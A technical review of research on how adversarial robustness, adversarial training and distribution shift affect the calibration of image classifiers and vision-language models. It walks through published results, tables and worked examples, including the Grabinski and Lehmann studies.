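People often confuse two claims that link adversarial robustness to calibration. The first is that, within a single network, the images that are easiest to attack have the least reliable confidences. The second is that networks that resist attacks are better calibrated than networks that don't. Evidence for the first claim compares images within one network, so it can't show which of two networks is better calibrated.

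### Fragile inputs

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the claim about inputs on a ResNet-29 with 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet with 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-101 with 77.7% on ImageNet. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that made the network give a different answer. They ranked the images by the size of that change, divided them into ten equal groups and calculated each group's accuracy, average confidence and ECE.

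Accuracy and confidence both rose from the most fragile group to the most robust, but confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest for fragile images and almost zero for robust ones. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most fragile group was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that a larger training set and less overfitting might explain this. They also trained networks several times from different starting points and found that predictions for fragile images varied most from run to run.

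They explain this by the decision boundary, the border in the space of possible images where a network switches from one answer to another. A fragile image lies close to that border, so a calibrated network should be unsure about it, but an overconfident network still gives it high confidence.

Part of the pattern follows from differences in accuracy, because an overconfident network's ECE cannot exceed its error rate within any group. If the network classifies 99.9% of the most robust images correctly, its ECE on them is at most 0.001, whereas in a group with 60% accuracy its ECE could be as high as 0.4. Any ranking that put the hard images at one end would produce some of the same pattern, and Qin and colleagues did not compare robustness with another measure of difficulty.

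The pattern also depends on the network being overconfident. Suppose a two-class network is right on 60% of its fragile images, with a confidence of 0.80, and on all its robust images, with a confidence of 0.999. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 for the fragile images and almost zero for the robust ones. A temperature of 3.4 lowers the two confidences to 0.60 and 0.88 without making any image easier or harder to attack. The fragile images then have no gap, and the robust ones have a gap of 0.12.

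### Softer labels for fragile images

Ordinary label smoothing gives every training image the same softened target. Qin and colleagues' method, AR-AdaLS, adjusts the target to the fragility of the image:

1. Train an ordinary network of the same design, and measure how large a change each training image needs before the network's answer changes.
2. Sort the training images into ten equal groups by this distance, and do the same with a set of held-out images.
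3. Start training a new network with a target of 1 for the true class in every group.
4. After each pass through the training data, calculate average confidence minus accuracy on each held-out group. Multiply the result by a small rate and subtract it from the true-class target of the matching training group.
5. Keep the target between 1/*K* and 1, where *K* is the number of classes, and share the remainder equally among the other classes.

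Suppose the most fragile held-out images have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70. With the rate of 0.005 that Qin and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the target for fragile training images drops from 1 to 0.999 after that pass. The target keeps dropping while the network is overconfident on the group, and rises if the network becomes underconfident. The method needs held-out images because a network soon gives nearly all its training images a confidence close to 1.

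The table gives the ECE of each method in percent. CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
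| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Mixup | 0.78 | 1.69 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

The results on clean data come from a Wide ResNet and those on corrupted data from the ResNet-29 and ResNet-101, so the columns should not be compared with one another. AR-AdaLS did not change accuracy much.

The version with one group adapts its targets in the same way but ignores robustness, so comparing against it isolates the effect of sorting by robustness. On CIFAR-10-C, sorting lowered ECE from 9.6% to 6.4%. The CIFAR-100 network's ECE also fell, from 2.6% to 2.3%, when Qin and colleagues measured robustness better by attacking the network again during training instead of relying on distances from an earlier network.

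Temperature scaling did almost as well in some tests, with far less work. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its ECE was 14.0%, compared with 14.2% for AR-AdaLS with the earlier distances and 13.2% with the updated ones. Qin and colleagues do not report results for temperature scaling on CIFAR-10-C, so we don't know how much of the fall from 16.7% to 6.4% it could have achieved.

AR-AdaLS uses attacks only to measure distances and trains the network on unattacked images. It is not a defence against attacks, and Qin and colleagues do not report how well the trained networks resist them. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, still describe it as improving calibration "through adversarial training". Their description is an example of the claim about inputs being restated as the claim about models.

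### Models that resist attacks

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, tested the claim about models on 71 adversarially trained networks (49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet) from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models that resist attacks. They compared each with a normally trained network of the same architecture, using clean images and images altered by PGD or Square Attack.

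The adversarially trained networks were less overconfident on all three kinds of image, but the paper defines overconfidence unusually, as a network's average confidence on its wrong answers. It defines underconfidence as the average of 1 minus the network's confidence on its right answers. By this definition of overconfidence, a perfectly calibrated network that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 has an overconfidence of 0.8. A network that gives every answer 0.5 has an overconfidence of only 0.5, even if it is right 95% of the time and therefore badly calibrated. Lowering all of a network's confidences reduces its overconfidence by this measure, whether or not its calibration improves.

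If *o* is overconfidence in this sense, *u* is underconfidence and *e* is the error rate, then

$$o\,e - u\,(1-e) = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy},$$

and ECE is at least the size of this difference. Suppose an ordinary network has an error rate of 5%, with *o* = 0.80 and *u* = 0.01. Its average confidence is 0.03 above its accuracy. An adversarially trained network has an error rate of 15%, with *o* = 0.50 and *u* = 0.25. It is much less overconfident on its mistakes, but its average confidence is 0.14 below its accuracy, so its ECE is at least 0.14.

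Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that adversarially trained models, although consistently less overconfident than ordinary ones, are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

Their clearer result concerns ranking, as measured by AUROC, which changed greatly under attack:

| Network | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
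| PreActResNet-18, adversarially trained | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, adversarially trained | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

Under PGD, the ordinary PreActResNet-18 was nearly always more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers, so rejecting its least confident answers would mostly discard correct ones. The adversarially trained version was generally more confident in its correct answers. On clean images, the ordinary networks were slightly better at separating correct answers from mistakes. Across the whole collection, Grabinski and colleagues found that confidence was about equally useful for detecting mistakes in ordinary and robust networks, both on clean images and under Square Attack. They suspect that the robust networks had overfitted to the gradient-based attacks used in training.

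The architecture may matter too. Two adversarially trained networks were unusually confident when right and unsure when wrong. One used a modified method of shrinking the image inside the network, and the other adjusted its activation functions (the curves applied to signals between layers) during training. The second was the only network in the collection without the standard activation function. Neither change made much difference on corrupted images.

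The networks in each pair also differ in ways other than adversarial training. Some robust networks had training images that their ordinary counterparts lacked, and the training recipes varied. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) introduces a benchmark that standardises architectures, image augmentation and attacks for such comparisons.

### The reported ECE of 0.67

Grabinski and colleagues also report an average ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. But 0.67 cannot be the standard ECE of accurate, confident networks, so these figures are weaker evidence for the claim about models than they appear.

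The ordinary networks in the 49 CIFAR-10 pairs had an average accuracy of 92.2%, or an error rate of 7.8%. ECE is at most the error rate plus 1 minus the average confidence, so an ECE of 0.67 would require an average confidence of no more than about 0.40. But Grabinski and colleagues report that ordinary networks are highly confident in both their right and their wrong answers. If those networks were overconfident at every confidence level, their average ECE could not exceed 0.078.

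Other measurements are far lower. Qin and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.025 on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary Wide ResNet, and Emde and colleagues measured 0.031 for an ordinary PreActResNet-18. Grabinski and colleagues' collection also includes both architectures.

The results under attack are just as puzzling. In the workshop version of the paper, Grabinski and colleagues report that PGD lowers the accuracy of ordinary networks from roughly 78–95% on clean images to 4–18%. A confident network's ECE should rise steeply when nearly all its answers become wrong. But the reported average ECE barely changes. It is 0.674 on clean images, 0.681 under PGD and 0.664 under Square Attack.

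The formula in the paper offers a possible explanation, because it defines a family of calibration errors with an exponent *p*:

$$\text{ECE}_p = \Bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy at that confidence}\bigr|^{p}\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1, this is ordinary ECE. With *p* = 2, it is the square root of the average squared gap, which still could not exceed 0.28 for overconfident networks with an average error rate of 7.8%. As *p* approaches infinity, it approaches the largest gap at any confidence level. That gap can be 0.67 even for a very accurate network if a few predictions fall at a badly calibrated level. The paper doesn't give the value of *p*.

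The figure may instead reflect the average confidence on wrong answers, which can stay nearly the same even when the number of wrong answers changes. The paper does not show which interpretation is correct, so the 0.67 is not good evidence that ordinary networks have a higher ECE than robust ones.

On clean CIFAR-100 images, the average expected calibration error (ECE) is almost the same for ordinary networks (0.308) and robust ones (0.296), though it varies widely within both groups. Under PGD attack, ordinary networks have a slightly lower average ECE than robust ones (0.216 against 0.231). Grabinski and colleagues caution that ECE is hard to interpret when a model is wrong more than half the time.

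### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

Adversarial training alters each training image to raise the network's loss, then trains the network on the altered image. The network therefore keeps misclassifying training images for much longer than one trained normally, so it can't lower its loss by pushing every confidence towards 1. It learns confidences that suit the altered images, and these can be too low for clean images, which are easier to classify.

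Some invented figures, which continue the example of the two networks above, show the effect:

| Training | Test images | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 95% | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 85% | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 55% | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Adversarial training removes nearly all of the ordinary network's large overconfidence on attacked images. On clean images, the ordinary network is overconfident by only 0.03, and adversarial training overcorrects, leaving the network underconfident. A temperature below 1 could raise the adversarially trained network's confidence on clean images to 0.85, but it would also raise its confidence on attacked images, where it is already slightly overconfident.

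Emde and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using ECE with equal-mass bins. On clean images, calibration error was higher in the adversarially trained networks, rising from 3.1% to 20.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.7% to 9.0% on ImageNet. This is only one pair of networks per dataset, but it agrees with the weak tendency towards higher calibration error in the matched pairs of the 326-model survey. That survey also found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration.

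Lower confidence could still help on clean images if the ordinary network were badly overconfident, like the ResNet with an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100. But the benefit would come from the lower confidence, not the resistance to attack, and temperature scaling could provide it without reducing accuracy. Adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy. In one of Grabinski and colleagues' pairs, the ordinary network's clean accuracy was 94.5% and the robust network's was 79.8%.

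This mechanism does not explain why accuracy under PGD tracked ECE in the survey of small CIFAR-10 architectures, because none of those networks was trained on attacked images.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can ruin a network's calibration without changing any of its answers. Suppose a two-class network is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, so its ECE is zero. An attacker who knows the right answers alters each image slightly, lowering the confidence to 0.51 where the network is right and raising it to 0.99 where it is wrong. The accuracy is still 80%, but the ECE is now about 0.59.

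Galil and El-Yaniv showed in 2021 that such attacks work on real networks. Emde and colleagues extended them to attacks that push confidence in a chosen direction while leaving every answer unchanged. The table gives the calibration error in percent. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Effect of the attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
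|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.1 | 20.7 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Raises confidence in the network's answer | 5.2 | 11.9 | 23.7 | 0.9 |
| Lowers confidence in the network's answer | 11.9 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 13.5 |
| Lowers the probability of the true class | 18.8 | 23.5 | 47.2 | 11.6 |

The most damaging attack on the ordinary networks lowers the probability of the true class. This reduces confidence in correct predictions and can increase confidence in incorrect ones, as in the two-class example. On ImageNet, the attack raised the calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%.

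Adversarial training made calibration more stable. The same attack raised the adversarially trained ImageNet network's calibration error only from 9.0% to 11.6%. But stable calibration can still be poor. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had a higher calibration error with no attack than the ordinary network had under any of these attacks.

The second row also confirms that the adversarially trained networks' confidence had mostly been too low. Raising their confidence in their own answers made them better calibrated on both datasets, and the ImageNet network became almost perfectly calibrated.

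These attacks matter wherever people act on the probabilities. Emde and colleagues give the example of a lender that sets interest rates from predicted risks of default. If an attacker distorts the probabilities, the lender could charge risky customers too little or lose safe ones to competitors. The lender would not detect the problem by checking accuracy alone.

### Training methods that target confidence

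In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) train a network to give high confidence on clean images and low confidence on attacked ones, and let it reject any image on which its confidence is too low. An attacker then has to keep the confidence high as well as change the answer. Ordinary adversarial training often fails against kinds of attack it did not include. They report that their network, trained on one kind of attack, also resisted larger changes, several other kinds of attack and corrupted images. It was more accurate on clean images than an ordinary adversarially trained network.

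Despite its name, the method is not designed to lower ECE. With ten classes, it encourages a confidence of 0.1 on attacked images, so a network that still classifies those images correctly is underconfident. The method also keeps full-confidence targets for clean images, so it does little to prevent ordinary overconfidence. Qin and colleagues trained networks with the method, using small perturbations, and tested them on clean images. ECE was 2.37% on CIFAR-10, close to the 2.49% of ordinary training, and 7.95% on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.11% for ordinary training.

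*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) addresses underconfidence instead. Its inverse attack searches for a small change to an image that leaves the network's answer correct but makes its confidence as low as possible. In one example, a ResNet-50 recognised a photograph of a Samoyed dog with 40.1% confidence, and still recognised the altered photograph with only 2.3%. Inverse adversarial training adds such images to the training data with their correct labels, so the network learns to be more confident about them. Combining it with ordinary adversarial training is a sensible response to the overshoot in the invented figures, because the two methods push confidence in opposite directions.

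In tests on CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues found that the combination resisted PGD about as well as adversarial training alone. It also resisted the inverse attack well, with less miscalibration than the other methods when the changes were small.

However, these results don't establish that the combined network is well calibrated. Cheng and colleagues measure calibration by adding up the signed gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. The total is average confidence minus accuracy, so overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another. Under PGD, confidence-calibrated adversarial training scored closest to zero because it lowered confidence regardless of accuracy. The paper reports no ECE for clean images, and the two tables meant to compare the training methods are blank, so the evidence consists of graphs.

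The inverse attack was also much weaker without access to the network. When Cheng and colleagues tested altered images on the network they were designed for, average confidence was 0.24 to 0.72 below accuracy. On other networks, the same kind of images produced confidence slightly above accuracy, by 0.07 at most.

### Certified calibration

Testing a network against known attacks can't rule out a stronger attack. Certification instead proves a limit on what any attack of a given size can do. Emde and colleagues extend certification from single predictions to the calibration of a whole set of predictions.

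They start with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and combines the results. A small change to the image has only a limited effect on the combined result, because the noisy copies of the original and altered images largely overlap. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer appears with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, then no change smaller than

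$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, *R* is about 0.32. This is a straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, it would change each one by about 0.006.

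A similar formula limits the confidence. If the smoothed confidence is *z*, then after any change of size *r* it must lie between

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

With σ = 0.25, a confidence of 0.90 stays between 0.81 and 0.95 for any change of size up to 0.1. With σ = 0.5, it stays between 0.86 and 0.93, but the stronger noise makes the images harder to classify. Both certificates hold only with high probability, because they are computed from a finite number of noisy copies.

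The limits on each prediction's confidence give an exact worst case for the Brier score, calculated on whether each answer is right. This worst case occurs when every right answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer has its highest. Suppose a network gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.90 and 90 of them are right. Its Brier score is 0.09 and its ECE is zero. If an attack can move each confidence anywhere between 0.81 and 0.95, the Brier score can rise to at most about 0.12.

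In this example, the same confidences also raise the ECE from 0 to about 0.27. In general, though, the worst case for the Brier score isn't the worst case for ECE. Right and wrong answers in the same bin partly cancel, so an attacker would choose confidences that separate them. Finding the maximum ECE means choosing a bin and a confidence within it for every prediction at once, subject to each prediction's limits. Emde and colleagues solve this problem approximately. Their solver found higher errors than two simpler methods, but it may miss the true maximum, so its result is an estimate of the worst-case ECE and not a strict guarantee.

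Both calculations cover only images for which the network's answer is certified not to change under any attack within the chosen distance.

Emde and colleagues also took adversarially trained networks and trained them further on images altered to worsen calibration. The table gives each method's lowest estimated worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10 among networks with close to the best certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network provably classifies correctly under any change of a given size.

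| Size of change | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, adversarial training | Worst-case ECE, calibration attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The extra training made little difference for small changes but lowered the estimated worst-case ECE by seven to nine points for larger ones, without reducing certified accuracy. On ImageNet the improvement was only one or two points. Even after this training, the estimated worst-case ECE at a distance of 0.20 was 27%. A hospital that referred patients when the model's confidence was below 0.9 could not rely on that threshold under attack, even though the certified diagnoses would not change.

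## Shifted data and specialised fields

People often use a model on data unlike its training data, such as blurred photographs, cloudy satellite images or scans from another hospital. If a well-calibrated model keeps most of its accuracy on such data, its average confidence can't be far above its accuracy unless its confidence rises. In most tests, however, accuracy falls sharply, and calibration then depends on how much confidence falls too. Neither accuracy nor calibration on data like the training data predicts that fall well.

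### How a shift changes ECE

Let the gap *g* be a model's average confidence minus its accuracy, so that a positive gap means overconfidence. If a shift lowers accuracy by Δ*a* and average confidence by Δ*c*, then

$$g_{\text{shifted}} = g_{\text{clean}} + (\Delta a - \Delta c).$$

ECE is at least the size of this gap, and equals it if the model errs in the same direction at every confidence level.

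Suppose three models have the same accuracy: 90% on clean images, 80% under mild blur and 60% under severe blur. Their confidence falls half as fast as their accuracy, and each errs in one direction throughout. Each cell gives average confidence and ECE.

| Model on clean images | Clean | Mild blur | Severe blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.20 |
| Calibrated | 0.90 / 0 | 0.85 / 0.05 | 0.75 / 0.15 |
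| Underconfident | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.75 / 0.05 | 0.65 / 0.05 |

The underconfident model has the highest ECE on clean images and the lowest under severe blur. Its ECE stays below the clean value as long as accuracy falls more than confidence does, but by less than 0.20, which is twice the original gap between them. This could explain why the newer ImageNet models that Hekler and colleagues tested became better calibrated as they became less accurate. All three models are equally robust, so no measure of robustness could distinguish them.

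Robustness can limit overconfidence on new data. If a model has no gap on clean data and its confidence doesn't rise on the new data, the new gap is at most Δ*a*, so a model that loses three points of accuracy can be overconfident by at most 0.03 on average. Its ECE could still be higher if errors at different confidence levels cancel in the average, or if its confidence fell much further than its accuracy.

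### Seven methods on corrupted data

The first large test of calibration under shift came from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They compared an ordinary network with six ways of getting better probabilities:

- temperature scaling, fitted on clean data;
- an ensemble of ten networks trained separately;
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages many predictions;
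- stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a range of plausible values for each weight;
- dropout and SVI applied only near or at the last layer, as two further methods.

They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested both on images damaged in 16 ways, each at five strengths. They also used a third network to predict whether people would click on advertisements, and shifted its data by randomly replacing some of the category labels with others.

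The table gives the median ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset, followed by the 75th percentile.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
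| SVI, last layer | 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.127 / 0.162 |

Temperature scaling still helped on images in this experiment, although later papers often cite the experiment as evidence that scaling fails under shift. It cut the median ECE on CIFAR-10 by more than half, but left large errors under the worst damage, where ensembles did much better. Scaling was worse than doing nothing only on the advertising data. That would happen if the temperature fitted to the clean data had raised the network's confidence, leaving it further above accuracy after the shift.

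Ensembles were also the most accurate method on damaged images, so accuracy and calibration improved together. The networks in an ensemble probably disagree more on damaged images, which would lower their averaged confidence as accuracy falls. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks on CIFAR-10 to check whether the ensemble's greater total size explained its advantage. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and heavy damage. Minderer and colleagues later found that larger models in most families had lower ECE under heavy damage, so the result may not hold for other networks.

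Accuracy on unshifted data was a poor guide to which method would perform best under shift. On handwritten digits, SVI was the least accurate method before the shift but had by far the best Brier score once the digits were heavily rotated or moved. It lost that lead on CIFAR-10 and was too difficult to train on ImageNet. On the advertising data, the ranking also depended on the metric, since the ensemble had a better Brier score than the ordinary network at most levels of shift but a slightly higher median ECE.

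All these comparisons vary the method and keep the network design nearly fixed. They show which methods help under shift, but give little evidence about whether the more robust of two published models will be better calibrated.

### Satellite images under cloud

In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly with 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its outputs for four datasets of land and building types. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five strengths.

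On clean images, the satellite and ordinary encoders performed almost equally, with average accuracies of 84.7% and 83.9% and ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. Under medium cloud, the third strength, average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell to 34%. ECE rose to 0.40 for the satellite encoders and 0.24 for the ordinary ones, nearly always because they were overconfident.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | ECE, medium cloud | Change with temperature scaling | Change with ensemble |
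|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny | 83.5% | 0.064 | 0.09 | +0.069 | +0.007 |
| Prithvi-v2 | 82.5% | 0.062 | 0.59 | −0.066 | −0.026 |
| Panopticon | 88.1% | 0.023 | 0.23 | +0.027 | +0.005 |
| Clay | 84.9% | 0.025 | 0.50 | +0.015 | −0.051 |
| OLMo-Base | 83.7% | 0.044 | 0.44 | −0.022 | −0.093 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.9% | 0.030 | 0.27 | −0.025 | −0.030 |

The last two columns show how much each method changed ECE under medium cloud. Swin-Tiny, trained on ordinary photographs, had the highest ECE of all 16 encoders on clean images and the lowest under medium cloud. Prithvi, a satellite encoder, had almost the same accuracy and ECE as Swin-Tiny on clean images, but its ECE under medium cloud was more than six times Swin-Tiny's.

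Temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised Swin-Tiny's ECE under cloud and lowered Prithvi's, which suggests that Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images and Prithvi overconfident. But opposite starting gaps of about 0.06 between confidence and accuracy account for only 0.13 of the 0.50 difference between the two models under cloud. The rest must come from how far each model's accuracy and confidence fell. Even with scaling, Swin-Tiny would have an ECE of about 0.16 under cloud, still the lowest of the 16.

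Across the full set, temperature scaling raised ECE under medium cloud for ten encoders and lowered it for six. Ensembles helped 11 of the 15 encoders tested. Under the heaviest cloud they helped only nine, and they harmed Prithvi, which they had helped under medium cloud. These ensembles were much weaker than those of Ovadia and colleagues, because all five members used the same frozen encoder and differed only in the linear classifier. Lehmann and colleagues also trained the members with a different optimiser from the one used for the single classifier, so averaging may not explain every change.

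A third method, a Gaussian-process classifier, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. A general drop in confidence would have both effects.

#### How far one ranking predicts another

Lehmann and colleagues compared the encoders' rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is positive when encoders that do well on one measure tend to do well on the other. Clean accuracy correlated at 0.39 with accuracy under medium cloud but only 0.27 with calibration there. A correlation of 0.27 means that in about 64% of pairs, the encoder with higher clean accuracy would also be better calibrated under cloud. Clean calibration correlated at 0.07 with calibration under cloud.

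Accuracy on the damaged images was a better predictor. Its correlation with calibration on the same images was about 0.4 to 0.6 in most conditions, though close to zero under severe noise. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since nearly all the encoders were overconfident on damaged images, and higher accuracy at the same confidence narrows the gap between the two. Under severe noise, accuracy falls to near chance for nearly every encoder, so it hardly varies and differences in confidence determine the calibration ranking. This proxy also has little practical use for anyone who has the model and test data, because the labels and predictions needed to measure accuracy are enough to calculate ECE directly.

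With 16 encoders, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would fall outside ±0.36 about 5% of the time by chance. The correlations of 0.27 and 0.07 are therefore consistent with no relationship, and the difference between them could also be due to chance. The clean ECE ranking is noisy too. Three of the four test sets have only about 1,000 images, on which a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidences would show an ECE of about 0.038. Most of the encoders' confidences are higher than an even spread would give, which reduces the noise, but many of the differences among clean ECEs in the range 0.02 to 0.06 could still be due to chance. This noise may partly explain the weak link between clean and shifted calibration. The differences in ECE under cloud are far too large to be due to chance, and the ECE rankings under medium and full cloud agreed well, with a correlation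 of 0.72.

Small training sets, which are common in specialised fields, had a similar effect to damage. When Lehmann and colleagues cut the training data from 75% of the available images to 1%, the accuracy ranking stayed fairly stable (correlation 0.75), but the calibration ranking changed much more (correlation 0.28).

#### What temperature could not repair

Damage to the images also made confidence less useful for finding mistakes. On clean images, dropping the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy on the rest. Under heavy cloud and noise, this gain disappeared, so overconfidence on average was not the only problem.

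The features of the satellite encoders changed less than those of the ordinary encoders when images were damaged. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the classifier's input therefore carried little sign of the damage, so its confidence stayed high. Panopticon is evidence that this explanation is incomplete, because its features were also stable but it made the fewest of the confident errors the team linked to the problem. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and training recipe, so learning from satellite images may not be the cause of the worse calibration.

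They repeated the work on five datasets in which a model labels every pixel, and the calibration ranking again did not hold under noise. They excluded a sixth dataset, on finding buildings, because most of each image was background. All 15 encoders scored within 0.03 of one another on it, and a very small network matched or beat every satellite encoder. Yet the rankings on this dataset were among the most stable when images were damaged. When one class dominates, a stable ranking may only show that the models' predictions hardly depend on the input.

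### Medical images from other sources

*MVC-Bench* addresses similar questions for eight models that work with images and text, some general and some medical. It covers retinal photographs, tissue samples and chest X-rays. It adapts each model with 16 labelled examples per class, using several calibration methods, and then tests it on images from the same dataset and from others. The shifts include different equipment, patients and proportions of disease, so they are less uniform than added blur or cloud.

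For each model, they ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on the original dataset and again on a new one. The average rank correlation over 30 comparisons was −0.06. Seventeen were negative, and none was significantly positive. With seven methods, the correlation is significant only if the two rankings agree on at least 18 of 21 pairs, so a single non-significant result means little. An average near zero over 30 comparisons is better evidence that the ranking didn't carry over, although the comparisons share models and datasets. The methods were calibrated on one source of images, whereas Wald and colleagues' guarantee for new domains requires calibration on many.

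The results also contain real cases in which ECE fell with accuracy. One method, ECCV_ZS, keeps a model's logits within the range they had before adaptation. With a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50, it gave these averages on retinal images:

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 72.1% | 0.283 |
| Other sources | 28.0% | 0.188 |

An ECE of 0.283 is slightly higher than the error rate of 0.279, so overconfidence alone cannot explain it. If the model was underconfident throughout on the first images and overconfident throughout on the others, its average confidence was about 0.44 on the first and 0.47 on the others. In that case, confidence hardly changed while accuracy fell by 44 points, and ECE improved because confidence happened to be closer to the new accuracy. The published table gives the same first-row figures for another version of CLIP, so one of the entries is probably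 a mistake, but ECE fell under shift for both versions and for a third.

MedCLIP, a medical model, shows the reverse on X-rays. Without any added calibration method, its accuracy rose from 66% on the original dataset to 79% on the other, but its ECE also rose, from 0.24 to 0.29. An ECE of 0.29 again exceeds the error rate, here 21%, which suggests that the model was underconfident and became more so because its accuracy rose faster than its confidence. A model can therefore be more accurate on changed data and still have less reliable probabilities.

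These cases help explain why the correlation between accuracy and ECE changed sign with the calibration method and the model. Higher accuracy at the same confidence reduces ECE if the model is overconfident everywhere, but increases ECE if the model is underconfident.

The individual correlations are too uncertain to support more than that. The benchmark has four datasets of retinal images, three of tissue and two of X-rays. A correlation from two points is always 1 or −1, and one from four points must be beyond about ±0.95 to be statistically significant. Training the same model from different random starting points also changed the results. For MedCLIP on retinal images, the standard deviation of ECE over three runs was 2.5 percentage points, enough to reorder methods with similar scores.

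### Robots that follow instructions

In robotics, being right can mean completing a whole task. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) studied models that take a camera image and an instruction, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and produce commands for a robot arm. These models choose each command as a series of tokens, as a language model chooses words. Zollo and Zemel used the average probability of the tokens chosen before the first movement as the model's confidence that it would complete the task.

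They tested four models on four sets of simulated tasks, with ten tasks per set and 50 starting positions per task. Adding compressed versions of one model gave 22 combinations of model and task set, each with 500 trials. The table below gives the success rate and ECE for the uncompressed models.

| Task set | OpenVLA | MolmoAct | NORA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 88.0% / 0.060 | 93.6% / 0.046 | 96.0% / 0.210 | 96.2% / 0.082 |
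| Spatial | 82.8% / 0.088 | 86.0% / 0.113 | 89.4% / 0.099 | 97.2% / 0.162 |
| Goal | 75.8% / 0.151 | 84.6% / 0.129 | 88.0% / 0.065 | 95.8% / 0.116 |
| "10" | 53.2% / 0.381 | 77.2% / 0.175 | 67.4% / 0.184 | 93.2% / 0.134 |

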